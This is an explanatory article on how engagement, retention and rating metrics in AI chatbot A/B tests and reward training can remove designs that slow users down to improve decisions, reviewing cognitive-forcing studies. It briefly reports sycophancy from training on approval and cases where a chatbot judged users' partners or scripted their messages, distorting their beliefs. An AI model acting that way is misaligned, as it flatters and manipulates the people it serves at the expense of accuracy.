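# Product metrics and AI designs that slow users down to improve their decisions

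## What effective friction is and how AI products are refined

Companies refine AI chatbots and assistants by randomly assigning users to two versions of a product and keeping the one that does better on measures such as messages sent, return visits, and thumbs-up ratings. Some designers and researchers have built versions that deliberately slow people down so that they think before taking the AI's advice. Such a version may leave users better off but do worse on these measures, in which case the company drops a feature that helped them.

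Suppose someone pastes two offers into a chatbot that helps people choose a phone contract, and asks which is cheaper over two years. An ordinary version names one immediately. A version designed to slow the user down first shows the question "Which would you pick, and why?" and gives its recommendation only after the person has written something. If the chatbot has missed a clause that raises the monthly price after the first year, the designer hopes that having tried the sum will help the person notice that the recommendation looks odd before they sign.

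Researchers have built designs similar to this box. *Probing How Users Interact with Turn-Level Design Frictions for AI Chatbots* (Chen and Gero, 2026) describes an interface called User Echo, in which people send a prompt and must then draft a tentative reply of their own before the model responds. The model first comments on the draft, then offers further ideas. In the "update" condition of the experiment in *To Trust or to Think* (2021), participants made a decision alone, then saw the AI's suggestion and could change their decision.

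Designs that make people think before they accept AI advice are generally called cognitive forcing. The idea comes from medicine and aviation. Older examples in *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (2026) include checklists, "diagnostic time-outs" and a rule that a doctor must consider an alternative before settling on a diagnosis. In AI products, these designs target overreliance, which means accepting AI advice when it is wrong. *Appropriate reliance on GenAI*, a Microsoft research review by Passi, Dhanorkar and Vorvoreanu, also describes the opposite error, under-reliance, which means rejecting advice that is right. Both errors matter for the phone contract, because a box that made people distrust every recommendation would prevent overreliance but leave them no better off.

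### Effective friction, obstruction and plain slowness

Friction is anything in a design that takes the user time or effort before they reach their goal. It is effective when it improves the user's decisions or results enough to outweigh that time and effort. As a rough calculation for the phone contract, suppose the box takes a minute, users value their time at £15 an hour (25 pence a minute), and the wrong contract costs £100 more over two years. The box then breaks even if it saves one person in 400 from the wrong contract. The share must be higher to make up for people who find the box irritating, close the window and choose with no help. The same box would hardly ever be worthwhile for a question about a film's running time, because a wrong answer does almost no harm. Whether friction is effective therefore depends on the task and the group of users.

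Related terms in the research literature include "productive friction" and "positive friction". *Better Slow than Sorry* (İnan, Sicilia and colleagues, 2025) defines positive friction as intentional moves that slow an interaction "in order to yield positive long-term impact", and allows that users may find these moves unwelcome. This definition depends on the designer's intent, whereas effective friction must produce the intended benefit.

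Obstruction is effort that does nothing for the user's own decision or result. The standard example is a cancel button three menus deep. The person has already decided to leave, and the hunt for the button helps only the company that wants to keep a subscriber. Obstruction can also come from people with good intentions. Chen and Gero tried, and dropped, a chatbot whose replies alternated capital and small letters at random, another whose text shook, and another that replaced some of the nouns with symbols. All of these slowed reading, and all made the replies hard to use. Their working test was where the effort goes: they counted friction as productive when it directed people's effort or attention to the task, to their own reasoning or to the content of the reply. Effort spent on managing the interface did not count. (The test is looser than it sounds. They kept a design in which people must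 hold down four keys at the corners of the keyboard to see the reply, on the ground that earlier work links physical effort to attention.)

Delay is harder to classify. A slow server makes users wait without requiring anything of them, and usability research has long treated fast response as a core principle. But a pause might give people time to think, and *The Impact of Response Latency and Task Type on Human-LLM Interaction* (2026) describes research that treats deliberate delay as a kind of positive friction. In one condition of *To Trust or to Think*, participants saw the message "AI is processing the image" for 30 seconds before the suggestion appeared, and the researchers expected them to form their own view while they waited. Chen and Gero judged that a long lockout suits an app that people want to use less, but may feel like a punishment in a quick chat exchange.

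An experiment can separate the effect of waiting from the effect of thinking. *Who Thinks First?* (Su, Rimell et al., 2026) describes a writing assistant that withheld its text-generating mode until the writer's essay contained a position and at least one argument for it. Each writer in a comparison group got that mode after the same number of minutes as a matched writer in the main group, regardless of what they had written. Because both groups wait equally long, comparing them can help show whether the writing requirement matters beyond the delay. For the phone contract, the equivalent control would be a version that shows a spinning wheel for as long as people take to fill in the box.

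### From proposal to shipped product

A refinement cycle starts when somebody proposes a change, such as rewriting the chatbot's standing instructions, switching the underlying model, retrieving documents in a new way, or adding a box where users enter their own answer.

The team then screens the change offline, before any user sees it. They run the old and new versions on a stored set of tasks, and people or another AI model grade the replies. *CharacterFlywheel* (Nie, Guan and colleagues, 2026) gives an unusually detailed account of this work at Meta, which tuned the AI characters that people chat with on Instagram, WhatsApp and Messenger. The checks included public benchmarks, side-by-side comparisons by human annotators, scores from models that predict what annotators prefer, and counts of faults such as needless refusals and a preachy tone.

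Schultzberg (2026), in *When Can You Ship on Evals Alone?*, writing from Spotify, gives the screening decision an exact form. Let X be the change in the offline score, and let τ be the true effect on the online measure the team cares about, which nobody has yet observed. The team picks a risk it can live with, α, of say 5%. Then:

- if P(τ ≤ 0 | X) ≤ α, the team ships the change without further testing;
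- if P(τ > 0 | X) ≤ α, the team kills it;
- otherwise the change goes to an A/B test.

The team has to estimate these probabilities from earlier launches, and the estimate is good only if the new change is the same kind of change as the earlier ones. A company that has only changed models and instructions has no record of what an offline score implies for a design like the question box, which alters what people do before they read the reply.

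An A/B test compares two versions of a product by assigning users to them at random. At Meta, Nie and colleagues typically gave each version 10% of the traffic and counted results over a readout window of one week.

Then the team reads a few metrics and decides. *Risk-aware product decisions in A/B tests with multiple metrics* (Schultzberg, Ankargren and Frånberg, 2024) describes how Spotify formalises this step with a decision rule that specifies what the company will do for every pattern of results. In the paper's example, the team wants minutes of music played to rise, requires that podcast minutes not fall too far, watches for crashes, and checks that the two groups are the intended sizes. The automated system for recommendation products in *AgentX* (2026) ends each test with a verdict of keep, extend or discard. If a metric crosses a danger threshold, the system sends the case to a person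 for review instead of discarding the change automatically.

Each released version becomes the baseline for the next round. Nie and colleagues went through 15 versions of their model, eight of them after the public launch in July 2024. The pace is far higher for product changes of all kinds. *Trustworthy Online Controlled Experiments*, a 2020 handbook by Kohavi, Tang and Xu, draws on companies that each ran more than 20,000 controlled experiments a year.

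### What each metric would record

| Metric | What it records for the phone-contract chatbot | When the team can read it |
|---|---|---|
| Engagement | Messages sent, minutes spent, days on which the person opened the chatbot | The same day |
| Retention | Whether the person came back within a set period | At the end of that period |
| Satisfaction | A thumbs-up on the recommendation, or a preference between two replies side by side | Within seconds |
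| Outcome | Whether the person ended up with the cheaper contract | Weeks later, or two years if only the bills can settle it |
| Guardrail | For example, the share of people who leave before they get a recommendation, with a limit on how far it may rise | During the test |

Nie and colleagues split engagement into breadth and depth. Breadth is the share of periods in the window (days, for instance) in which a user was active, averaged over all users in the group. Depth is total use divided by the number of people who used the product at all. A person who leaves because of the question box before sending a first message lowers breadth but is not counted in depth. Differential attrition, in which more people leave one version than the other, distorts any comparison among those who stay.

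*Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* (Han, Chen and colleagues, 2025), another paper from Meta, counts a user as retained if they are active between days 8 and 14 after their first active day. Someone who chose a phone contract well on day one may have no reason to open the chatbot in the second week.

Any of the other metrics can serve as a guardrail. The statistical test for a guardrail reverses the usual one. Schultzberg and colleagues start by assuming that the metric has fallen by the full permitted margin, and the change passes only if the data rule that out. With a margin of 1%, a team must show that daily use has fallen by less than 1%; failing to detect a fall is not enough.

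Outcome metrics are harder to collect than other metrics. The chatbot's logs do not record which contract the person signed or what they later paid. When an outcome would take too long to measure, a team can use a surrogate, an earlier measure that stands in for it. One example is whether the person opened the clause on price rises before choosing a contract. Some outcomes can be measured quickly. Schultzberg's running example is an AI support agent, and the outcome is whether it resolves the customer's problem without handing them to a human and without the customer making contact again within seven days.

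Engagement, retention and satisfaction are the dominant metrics for good practical reasons. Kohavi, Tang and Xu (2020), in *Metrics for Experimentation and the Overall Evaluation Criterion*, tell teams that a usable metric must be measurable within the experiment, computable, sensitive enough to move and timely. Counts of messages and visits meet all these conditions for every user with almost no extra work, because the product already logs them. Ratings are also quick and easy to collect, but not every user gives them. Han and colleagues report that about 0.1% of the Meta AI chatbot's messages receive the heart-shaped "Love" reaction, so these reactions are plentiful only because the chatbot sends so many messages. Kohavi and colleagues add that the combined measure a team steers by should be one it believes has a causal effect on its long-term objectives, though this condition is harder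 to check.

### When ratings become training data

Signals that plentiful can be used to train the model as well as to judge a finished version. Han and colleagues collected a million replies from the chatbot, each labeled for whether the user had left a Love reaction, and trained a second model to predict the probability of one. This second model is a reward model, which means that its scores are used in training to make higher-scoring replies more likely. They combined it with reward models for helpfulness, weighted 0.7, and safety, weighted 0.3, and tried weights of 0, 0.1 and 0.3 for love. They call the reaction a practical proxy and do not claim that it measures true satisfaction. One danger of training on approval is sycophancy, an AI system's tendency to agree with or flatter users at the expense of accuracy.

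Cursor, which makes an AI code editor, trains its model on how programmers respond to its suggestions. *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL* (Jain, 2025) gives a simplified version of the reward: 0.75 if the programmer accepts a suggestion, −0.25 if they reject it, and 0 if the model shows nothing. If the chance of acceptance is p, the expected reward for showing a suggestion is 0.75p − 0.25(1 − p) = p − 0.25, so the model learns to show a suggestion when it estimates at least a 25% chance of acceptance. The formula doesn't include whether the suggestion is correct, so a bad suggestion earns 0.75 if the programmer accepts it and −0.25 if a cognitive forcing design leads them to catch the problem. One can defend this for code, because people usually find out soon enough whether it runs, and Jain stresses that the real reward is more complicated.

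Time limits inside such signals can matter as much. One of the signals that Nie and colleagues used to select training examples was whether the user continued the conversation within ten minutes of a reply. A person who took a quarter of an hour over the phone contracts before typing again would count as somebody who had not continued. (Preferences from trained annotators carried more weight in their process than any user signal.)

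Jackson, Trapani and colleagues report in *Improving Composer through real-time RL* that Cursor trains its coding model on live signals and can ship an improved version as often as every five hours, after automatic checks for regressions. Jain describes Cursor's use of live signals as unusual, since most providers train on fixed datasets or pay people to label replies.

Training and A/B tests affect different kinds of friction. A question box is part of the interface, so training the model can't remove it, and someone has to decide to take it out. But a model's habit of asking clarifying questions, or of stating its assumptions before it answers, can fade over successive updates without anyone proposing to remove it.

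### The claim under test

The worry about product metrics is that effective friction scores badly on engagement, retention and satisfaction, and that repeated selection on such metrics then removes it from the product. İnan and colleagues made an early version of the first point about dialogue systems. They argued that the methods for steering and evaluating these systems both favour smooth, efficient conversations, for instance by penalising each additional turn.

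Repeated revisions can remove a feature that slows users down even when the pressure against it is mild, but this is not inevitable. If each new version carries a 10% risk of removing the feature, its chance of surviving 15 versions, the number Meta went through, is 0.9 to the power of 15, or about one in five. This calculation assumes that every version puts the feature at risk, but a company can exempt a feature it believes in or judge it by an outcome metric.

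Product metrics do not penalise friction as such. A buried cancel button may well raise retention for a while. The question box adds a message to every exchange, so a team that counts messages could find that the slower version scores higher. When friction does score badly, it is sometimes because it burdens people more than it helps them, and the team is right to drop it.

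## Checking that a slowing design improves decisions

A team has to show that a question box improves decisions before it considers how the box will perform on the team's metrics. If it doesn't, the team can drop it. A laboratory experiment is the easiest way to find out, because the researchers know the right answer to every question and choose how often the AI gets it wrong.

### The meal-swapping experiment

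The evidence that cognitive forcing reduces overreliance on AI begins with *To Trust or to Think*, by Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos, who knew of no earlier design built for this purpose and shown to work. They recruited 199 people through Amazon Mechanical Turk, a site for paid online tasks, and showed them pictures of meals. For each meal, participants chose the ingredient with the most carbohydrate and a low-carbohydrate replacement that tasted similar. They made each choice from a list of about ten, so random guessing would get the ingredient right 10% of the time and the complete swap right about 1% of the time.

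The simulated AI correctly identified the ingredient to remove in 75% of the meals. In the rest, it failed to recognise the main source of carbohydrate and recommended replacing the second-largest source, which was a low-carbohydrate food. An attentive person could catch this error because the screen listed the ingredients the AI had recognised, and the main source, such as rice, was missing.

One group of participants had no AI. Others immediately saw the AI's suggestion and an explanation, which gave the estimated carbohydrate saving and similarity in flavour for four possible replacements. In one variant, the AI also stated its confidence when it was unsure. The three forcing designs showed the same suggestion and explanation, but only after an extra step. In one, people had to click a button to see the advice, on the theory that people pay more attention to an explanation they have asked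 for. In the "update" design, they decided alone before seeing the advice. In the third, they waited 30 seconds for it. Each participant answered two blocks of 12 scored questions, with a different condition in each block.

| | No AI | AI with explanation | AI with forcing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chose the right ingredient to remove, all questions | 42% | 56% | 57% |
| Chose the right ingredient when the AI was wrong | 49% | 8% | 27% |
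| Made the best complete swap, all questions | 17% | 35% | 33% |
| Made the best complete swap when the AI was wrong | 18% | 3% | 9% |
| Removed the ingredient that the AI wrongly named | n/a | 64% | 48% |
| "I would like to use this system frequently" (1 to 5) | 3.13 | 3.78 | 3.62 |
| Trusted the AI's suggestions (1 to 5) | n/a | 3.91 | 3.72 |
| Found the system complex (1 to 5) | 3.19 | 2.64 | 2.95 |
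| Found the task difficult (1 to 5) | 3.66 | 2.86 | 2.84 |

When the AI was wrong, forcing raised the share of people who found the right ingredient from 8% to 27%. But 49% of people with no AI found it, so forcing made up less than half of the drop caused by the bad advice. Overreliance fell from 64% to 48% for the choice of ingredient and from 30% to 26% for the complete swap, though the second difference could easily be due to chance.

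Forcing made no significant difference to accuracy over all the questions, although Buçinca and colleagues had predicted that it would. The table allows a rough reconstruction of why. The AI was wrong on a quarter of the questions, so one can work backwards to the other three-quarters: when the AI was right, about 72% of people with plain explanations chose the right ingredient, against about 67% of people with forcing. (These figures come from rounded averages, and the gap between them may be noise.) If they are roughly right, forcing gained 19 points when the AI was wrong and lost 5 when it was right. Let e be the share of questions on which the AI is wrong. Forcing then improves accuracy only if

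19e > 5(1 − e), which means e > 5/24, or about 21%.

The same calculation for the complete swap gives a threshold of about 44%. A phone-contract chatbot that is wrong 2% of the time would be far below both thresholds, and a box that appeared on every question might lower the share of people who pick the cheaper contract. This fits the researchers' proposal to show the strongest forcing designs only in the small fraction of cases where a model predicts a substantial improvement, taking into account how uncertain the AI is.

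The three forcing designs did not differ significantly from one another on any measure, so it is unclear whether people have to commit to an answer of their own or whether waiting is enough.

The experiment's ratings do not establish that a forcing design must lower user satisfaction. The paper's abstract states that people gave the least favourable ratings to the designs that reduced overreliance the most. On average, though, people trusted and liked the forcing designs only slightly less, and neither difference was statistically significant. They did find them more complex. The claimed trade-off rests mainly on correlations. People who did better when the AI was wrong also tended to trust and like the system less. One would expect some of that under any design, since somebody who has just noticed that the AI overlooked the rice has good reason to trust it less.

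### Questions about an AI's plan

Picking an ingredient is a small, self-contained decision, but many AI products now write a multi-step plan and then a long document based on it, which gives the user much more to check. Ghosh, Sarkar and colleagues (2026), in *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans*, tested cognitive forcing in this setting with 214 people online and interviewed another 12.

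The online participants each reviewed AI plans and drafts for five writing tasks, such as analysing product reviews and tidying the minutes of a council meeting. Three of the plans contained a planted error: a nonsensical step, a missing essential step, or irrelevant steps. Participants first rated how ready the work was. They then answered a prompt about the plan, rated the work again and wrote feedback. The researchers counted participants as overreliant if, in their feedback, they accepted work that contained an error.

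The Assumptions prompt asked people to choose a step and say what the AI must have assumed to include it. They could pick from a list or write their own answer. The What-If prompt asked them to name the most critical step and work out what would happen if it failed or changed. A third group answered both prompts in turn, and a control group only clicked "Proceed".

Overreliance was lowest with the Assumptions prompt and highest with the What-If prompt, a significant difference. But the Assumptions group did not differ significantly from the control group, which had a button marked "Proceed" instead of a prompt. The experiment therefore shows that Assumptions works better than What-If, but leaves some doubt about whether either works better than no prompt. Answering both prompts did not significantly reduce overreliance compared with any other group, and people found it more mentally demanding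 than answering Assumptions alone.

Participants rated the pair of prompts as more helpful than either prompt alone, even though the pair did not measurably improve their reviews. Ghosh and colleagues write in their abstract that users perceived What-If as more helpful than Assumptions, but the difference between those two ratings was not significant.

Two features of the data call for caution about the Assumptions result. The researchers assigned people to the four versions in rotation, which should produce groups of nearly equal size. Yet 60 people finished in the control group, 59 with both prompts, 50 with What-If and only 45 with Assumptions, and the researchers attribute the gaps to people who left early. If so, the Assumptions group lost at least a quarter of its members. Should the less patient ones have been the first to go, the 45 who remained would look like careful reviewers even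 if the prompt did nothing. (The effort of answering can't be the whole explanation, since so many people finished with both prompts.)

The other problem is that a second analysis contradicts the raw figures. It adjusts for differences between people and between tasks, and it gives the Assumptions group less than half the control group's odds of writing accurate feedback, reversing the order of all four groups. It also makes the tasks with planted errors look easier than the tasks without them, although they were harder in the raw figures. Swapping the labels for accurate and inaccurate answers somewhere in the analysis would produce such a complete reversal, but Ghosh and colleagues interpret the result as it stands. Until someone resolves the discrepancy, a team should treat the advantage of Assumptions as a promising idea to test.

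In the phone contract example, the question "What has the chatbot assumed about the price after the first year?" directs people to the clause the chatbot missed, while "Which would you pick, and why?" leaves them to find it themselves. But whoever writes the more specific question has to know which assumption to ask about. Ghosh and colleagues had a language model write an Assumptions question for every step of each plan, and they note that producing good prompts of this kind in a real product remains hard.

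The interviews give some reason to doubt that people always resent being slowed down. Each of the 12 interviewees tried a version with the Assumptions prompt, one with the What-If prompt and one with no prompt. Six preferred Assumptions, four preferred What-If, and only one preferred no prompt, which seven called the least useful version. One interviewee who liked having no prompt said it let them "concentrate on the task without extra steps". But the interviewees were paid volunteers thinking aloud in front of a researcher, so they may have been more patient than someone hurrying to finish meeting minutes.

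### When a full explanation does better

In *Cognitive Forcing for Better Decision-Making*, De Jong, Paananen and colleagues (2025) tested the idea that an AI should hold something back so that people have to work out the rest. They ran two experiments. In the first, 264 people looked for the shortest path through a network whose links had different lengths. In the second, 210 people corrected spelling and grammar in short texts. Everyone received a suggested solution with no explanation, a partial explanation or a full explanation.

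Partial explanations reduced overreliance on wrong suggestions compared with no explanation. Full explanations, which spared people the extra work that partial ones required, reduced it further. If the study had compared only partial explanations with no explanation, the result would have looked like a success for friction.

This seems to conflict with research that Buçinca and colleagues cite, in which explanations of AI advice increased both trust in the AI and overreliance on it. This happened because people treated the presence of an explanation as a sign of competence and did not examine its content.

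An explanation probably helps most when it makes the answer easy to check. If an AI lists the length of every link on its suggested path, anyone can add them up and compare the total with another route. In the meal experiment, the figures for carbohydrate savings helped people choose between replacements, but they didn't cover the ingredient that the AI had failed to see. For the phone contract, a fluent paragraph about value for money would do little to reveal a missed price rise. The chatbot could instead show the price clauses from both contracts next to its sum, so that people can see whether it used them. This check takes the user a few seconds, and a team should test such a version against the question box before concluding that people need the box.

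Another alternative is for the AI to build on the user's reasoning without withholding anything. In *AI help me think but for myself*, Reicherts, Zhang and colleagues (2025) had people make investment decisions with two kinds of AI, one that recommended what to do and one that built on the person's own rationale. The second fitted better into people's thinking and led to slightly better outcomes, but the first took less effort and gave them more new ideas. An investor short of ideas might reasonably prefer the recommendation. The small study described in Science News' *Is AI bad for critical thinking?* also supports starting alone, since people who turned to a chatbot after partly working through a problem showed better critical thinking.

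Some friction saves time overall. If the phone-contract chatbot takes ten seconds to ask how much data the person uses, they may not have to repeat the comparison because the first one covered the wrong plans. Such savings are part of the argument for what İnan and colleagues call positive friction in dialogue systems. A study that measures time only up to the first answer would include the ten seconds but not the time saved later.

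### Who benefits

An average can hide large differences between users. Buçinca and colleagues looked for such differences by asking participants four questions about need for cognition, a personality trait that describes how much someone enjoys effortful thinking, and then splitting the participants at the median score.

When the AI was wrong, forcing raised the share of complete swaps that the high scorers got right from 2% to 11%. Among the low scorers, the share rose from 3% to about 6%, which could be chance. The researchers warn that forcing may widen the gap between the two groups, since the high scorers already did much better on the task overall.

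The evidence for this warning is mixed, because people who enjoy thinking gained only slightly more than others on the simpler half of the task. Forcing improved the choice of ingredient by 21 points among these high scorers and by 17 among low scorers, and both gains were significant. When the AI named the wrong ingredient, high scorers who saw plain explanations removed it 77% of the time, compared with 50% for low scorers, who made more mistakes of their own. High scorers may have gained more partly because they were following the AI more closely to begin with.

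High scorers gained the most from the forcing designs in this experiment, but they rated them lower than plain explanations on both trust (3.56 against 3.89) and wish to use the system often (3.44 against 3.75). Low scorers rated the two kinds of design about the same. The researchers suggest that people who are less keen on effortful thinking might both accept and need a stricter design, contrary to the usual instinct to offer demanding features only to enthusiasts.

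De Jong and colleagues also found that people with a high need for cognition benefited more from the AI's explanations, so the pattern extends beyond forcing to anything people must read with care. Ghosh and colleagues measured a related trait, actively open-minded thinking, which is roughly the willingness to weigh evidence against one's own view. People who scored higher on it were less likely to revise their rating of the AI's work after answering a prompt, perhaps because they had already considered the objections when they first rated it.

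When researchers exclude participants, they also change which users their results apply to. Buçinca and colleagues recruited 260 people and excluded 49 who, more than 55% of the time, chose ingredients that were not on the plate. All 49 had scored zero. Excluding them is sensible in an experiment, because people who click at random add only noise. But products have such users too, and a box that asks them a question will not make them read a contract, for example.

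### Feeling informed and being right

Research on learning has long shown that people can misjudge which methods help them, which is a reason not to replace these checks with asking users whether the box helped. Arcos, Hausman and Storm (2023), in *The Potential Benefits of Truth Checking as a Learning Activity*, describe an experiment by Kornell in which people studied vocabulary flashcards, either spread over several days or all in one day. Spacing produced better test results for 90% of participants, yet 72% believed they had learned more by cramming. Psychologists call methods like spacing "desirable difficulties" because they feel harder than the alternatives but work better. *To Trust or to Think* cites a similar result from classrooms, where students preferred passive instruction and thought they learned more from it, but actually learned more when they had to work actively.

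Conversely, a pleasant conversation can make people surer of something false. *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI* (2026) first considers an idealised reasoner who updates beliefs correctly on each new piece of evidence. If a chatbot selects evidence to fit what this reasoner already believes, the reasoner grows more certain of a wrong idea and gets no closer to the truth. In the paper's experiment, people tried to discover a hidden rule with an AI's help, and the default behaviour of a popular chatbot also raised their confidence without bringing them closer to the rule. Confidence would have been a misleading measure of success here. Approval may be no better, since *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* reports that people trusted and preferred models that distorted their judgment.

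A smaller study, *User Perceptions of Response Inconsistency and Trust in AI-Assisted Learning*, found that neither trust nor perceived effect on learning correlated with how accurately students did the task. With only 31 students, a correlation must reach about 0.36 to be statistically significant, so the study could easily have missed a moderate link between these perceptions and accuracy.

Users' feelings still matter. If a person finds the question box insulting, that is a real drawback, and only that person can report it. But a team should ask about the experience and measure the decision separately. If it also asks people how sure they are before they learn the right answer, it can see whether the box has made them more accurate or only more confident.

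### A checklist for studies of friction

These questions apply equally to a published experiment and to one that a team is about to run.

1. Did the researchers measure accuracy? A change of mind is not enough. In Ghosh and colleagues' experiment, people with the Assumptions prompt revised their ratings more often than the control group, but a revision can be from right to wrong. For the phone contract, the team can write pairs of offers whose two-year costs it has already worked out and count how many people choose the cheaper one. It should report the cases where the chatbot was right as well as those where it was wrong, or it will miss people whom the box talks out of good advice.

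2. Was the AI sometimes wrong? With a perfect chatbot, blind acceptance earns full marks. Suppose a team hopes for an effect as large as the fall from 64% to 48% in the meal experiment. To have an 80% chance of detecting it, the team needs about 150 people per version, each facing one piece of wrong advice. If it relies on a chatbot's natural errors and these occur 5% of the time, it needs about 3,000 people per version to collect as many. Planting errors in a laboratory test solves this problem, provided that people then learn the right answer. The errors should be as hard to spot as real ones. In an experiment by Tiffany Li and her team at the Stevens Institute of Technology, learners had only about a 15% chance of successfully reporting a chatbot's mistakes, although they had tools to check the answers and a small bonus for finding problems.

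3. Did anyone count the time? *To Trust or to Think* gives an average of 15 minutes for the whole study and no breakdown by design. Over a block of 13 questions, including the practice one, a 30-second wait adds up to six and a half minutes. Asking about effort does not settle the matter, because people can spend longer on a task without finding it harder. The team should record minutes until the person has finished the whole job, including any corrections.

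4. Who benefited, and who left? The team should decide before the test which groups it will compare; otherwise it can keep splitting the data until some group appears to gain. People who close the window belong in the count too. If they chose a contract without help, that contract is their result.

5. Did the effect last? A typical session took about 15 minutes in the meal experiment and an hour in the experiment on plans, so neither can reveal whether people still think about the question the fiftieth time they see it or just type "the first one" to make it go away. A separate matter is whether people become better judges when the prompt is gone. A team can test that by inviting them back after a few weeks and giving them two new contracts to compare without the box, and, for half of them, without the chatbot.

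## How the usual metrics score a slowing design

A team whose question box improved decisions in the laboratory will usually put it through the same A/B test as any other change. Some of the usual metrics fall when the box works, and others rise for reasons unrelated to better decisions.

### Time, abandonment and acceptance

The design adds a step, so users take longer to get an answer. Whether that counts against the design depends on the product. A team that builds a work tool tends to treat extra minutes as a drawback, while a team whose revenue depends on attention may record them as engagement. *Measuring What Matters* (Nkoom, 2026) reports that people who used the conversational search on Redfin, an American property site, spent longer per session than people who used the ordinary filters and were 47% more likely to request a tour. Nkoom advises teams not to reduce search time without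 also looking at what people achieve in it. The Redfin figures don't show that longer searches caused the tour requests, though, because keen buyers may have been more likely to try the new search.

Some people will probably abandon the chatbot when they see the box, but it is hard to say how many. In *Accepting AI's Suggestions Is Harder When You Think*, an article in Communications of the ACM, the psychologist Giuseppe Riva claims that in consumer applications "users typically abandon systems that impose cognitive demands", however much those demands improve their decisions. The article gives no figures for this, though it mentions an analysis of more than 100 studies by Louise David and colleagues at Radboud University, who found that people prefer to avoid mental effort across many kinds of task. But people who dislike effort may still put up with it to get a cheaper phone contract.

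In the meal-swapping experiment in *To Trust or to Think*, participants wanted to use the forcing designs significantly more than they wanted to work without AI, and only slightly less than they wanted plain explanations. That suggests the box would put few people off AI advice altogether, though some might switch to a rival chatbot that answers at once. But the participants received $2.50 for completing the study, so they had a reason to stay that a phone customer lacks. Riva's claim is plausible, but the experiment doesn't settle it. A team can check it for its own product by counting how many people close the window while the box is on the screen.

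The acceptance rate, which is the share of suggestions that users take up, should fall if the box stops people from accepting bad advice. A team that treats acceptance as a sign of quality will see the drop as a fault. Nkoom recommends reading acceptance alongside later results, because many acceptances followed by disappointing tours suggest overreliance. Acceptance also didn't track usefulness in *The RealHumanEval* (2024), an experiment in which programmers worked with several coding models. GPT-3.5 and CodeLlama-34b both reduced coding time compared with a smaller model, but programmers accepted 15% of GPT-3.5's suggestions and only 5% of CodeLlama-34b's. The researchers suspect that some of CodeLlama-34b's suggestions seemed to lack context, and that its slightly slower chat replies may also have counted against it.

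Slowing users down at one point in a product can make them accept more AI answers elsewhere. In one condition of the writing experiment in *Emerging Reliance Behaviors in Human-AI Content Grounded Data Generation* (2024), people had to write their own response before they saw the AI's. This did not reduce the harm from hallucinations (false statements that an AI makes up). People also relied on the AI more once they no longer had to write first, possibly to save effort after a demanding stretch. If a chatbot asks users to write their own answer first on one question in five, the team may therefore see fewer acceptances on that question and more on the other four.

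### Ratings and preferences

The box may irritate people and so lower the thumbs-up rate. A deeper problem with ratings is that people give them before they know how their decision turned out. *Who's in Charge?* (2026) analyses more than 500,000 rated exchanges with Anthropic's chatbot Claude to find conversations that could distort people's beliefs, value judgments or actions. In some, Claude judged the character of a user's partner or wrote messages for the user to send word for word.

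Conversations with a moderate or severe potential for such distortion received a higher share of thumbs-up than average, as did conversations in which users showed signs of having adopted a false belief. The share was well below average when users had acted on the AI's script or moral verdict, and those users often expressed regret. People probably mark down harm they have noticed, but somebody who hasn't spotted the price rise in a phone contract has no reason to press thumbs-down. Nobody rated a more cautious reply to the same message, so the study can't show how a slowing design would have scored.

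In the meal-swapping experiment, the people who most wanted to use the system again tended to do worse at finding the right ingredient, even on questions where the AI was right. Annoyance at catching an AI's mistake can't explain that, but perhaps people who paid less attention enjoyed themselves more.

Ratings can rise when dissatisfied users leave. Suppose 100 people would have rated the chatbot, 80 of them favourably, and the box makes ten of the other 20 leave before they rate. The thumbs-up rate rises from 80% to 89% (80 out of 90), although nobody is happier.

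A side-by-side test can't detect the box, because people compare only the replies and the box comes before them. It can detect when the model itself slows people down, for example by asking how much data they use before recommending a contract. That question would probably lose, since a reply that names a contract looks more useful at a glance.

Yet *Who's in Charge?* found a milder result when it tested a preference model, a type of reward model, on 360 artificial prompts designed to tempt a chatbot into taking over the user's judgment. Each prompt had 32 generated replies. As the preference model chose from more and more of them, the share of chosen replies that took over the user's judgment barely changed. The preference model had been trained to reward honesty and harmlessness as well as helpfulness, which may be why it was more neutral than users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. A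 team that selects replies by raw ratings could do more damage to a model's habit of slowing users down.

### Messages and return visits

The box adds a message to every comparison, so messages per session should rise unless people leave or get what they need sooner. Irvine, Boubert and colleagues (2023), in *Rewarding Chatbots for Real-World Engagement with Millions of Users*, would have counted a rise as an improvement. They worked on Chai, an app whose chatbots play friends, mentors and fictional characters, and assumed that people talk longer to a chatbot they enjoy. In the simplest version of their training data, they labelled a reply engaging if the user sent another message after it.

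For a coding assistant, a long conversation can be a bad sign. In *Reading Between the Lines*, a study of 372 developers at Google by Nam, Salawa and Chandra (2025), conversations lasted about ten turns when developers sounded displeased, about six when they sounded pleased, and about four when they sounded neutral. Many of the displeased developers were presumably still trying to get what they had asked for. Similarly, a ranking bug at the search engine Bing once made the results worse, which led people to search more. Choosing a phone contract is closer to fixing code than to chatting with a fictional character, so a rise in messages would be a poor argument for the box, even though it would appear as an improvement on the dashboard.

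Return visits could rise or fall. Someone who has chosen well may not need the chatbot again for two years, while someone who doubts the recommendation may come back the next day to check it. If people use the same chatbot for other decisions, good advice might bring them back more often, but it takes time to find out.

Companies have practical reasons to use short tests. *Unveiling the Impact of Multi-Modal Interactions on User Engagement* (2024) measured whether people returned to a chatbot platform the next day, because longer periods are expensive to test. At Chai, Irvine and colleagues normally counted messages over 12 hours. They ran a 30-day test of return visits only on systems that had beaten the previous best on conversation length, so a design that helped people finish sooner would not have reached the longer test.

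Users' mood only weakly predicts whether they return. Nam and colleagues compared how developers sounded over four weeks with whether they used the assistant in the next four. The correlation was 0.15, which accounts for about 2% of the variation in who came back.

### An invented test of the question box

The numbers in this example are invented. Suppose a team gives the ordinary phone-contract chatbot to 50,000 people and the version with the question box to another 50,000. Each person compares two contracts once. With the ordinary version, 10% of people accept a wrong recommendation. Asking for their own answer first lowers this to 8% and adds 12 seconds. About 2% of people leave a rating, which gives the team 1,000 ratings for the ordinary version. After seven days, the results look like this:

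| | Ordinary version | Question box | Standard reading |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time to a recommendation | Baseline | 12 seconds longer | Worse |
| Thumbs-up, among people who rated | 80% | 76% | Worse |
| Came back within seven days | 50% | 49% | Worse |
| Messages per comparison | Baseline | One more | Better, if the team counts it |
| Accepted a wrong recommendation | 10% | 8% | Not on the dashboard |

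With this many users, the falls in ratings and return visits are both unlikely to be due to chance. If the team had made return visits a guardrail and allowed a fall of at most half a point, the box would fail that test too. Under a standard decision rule, the team would discard the box.

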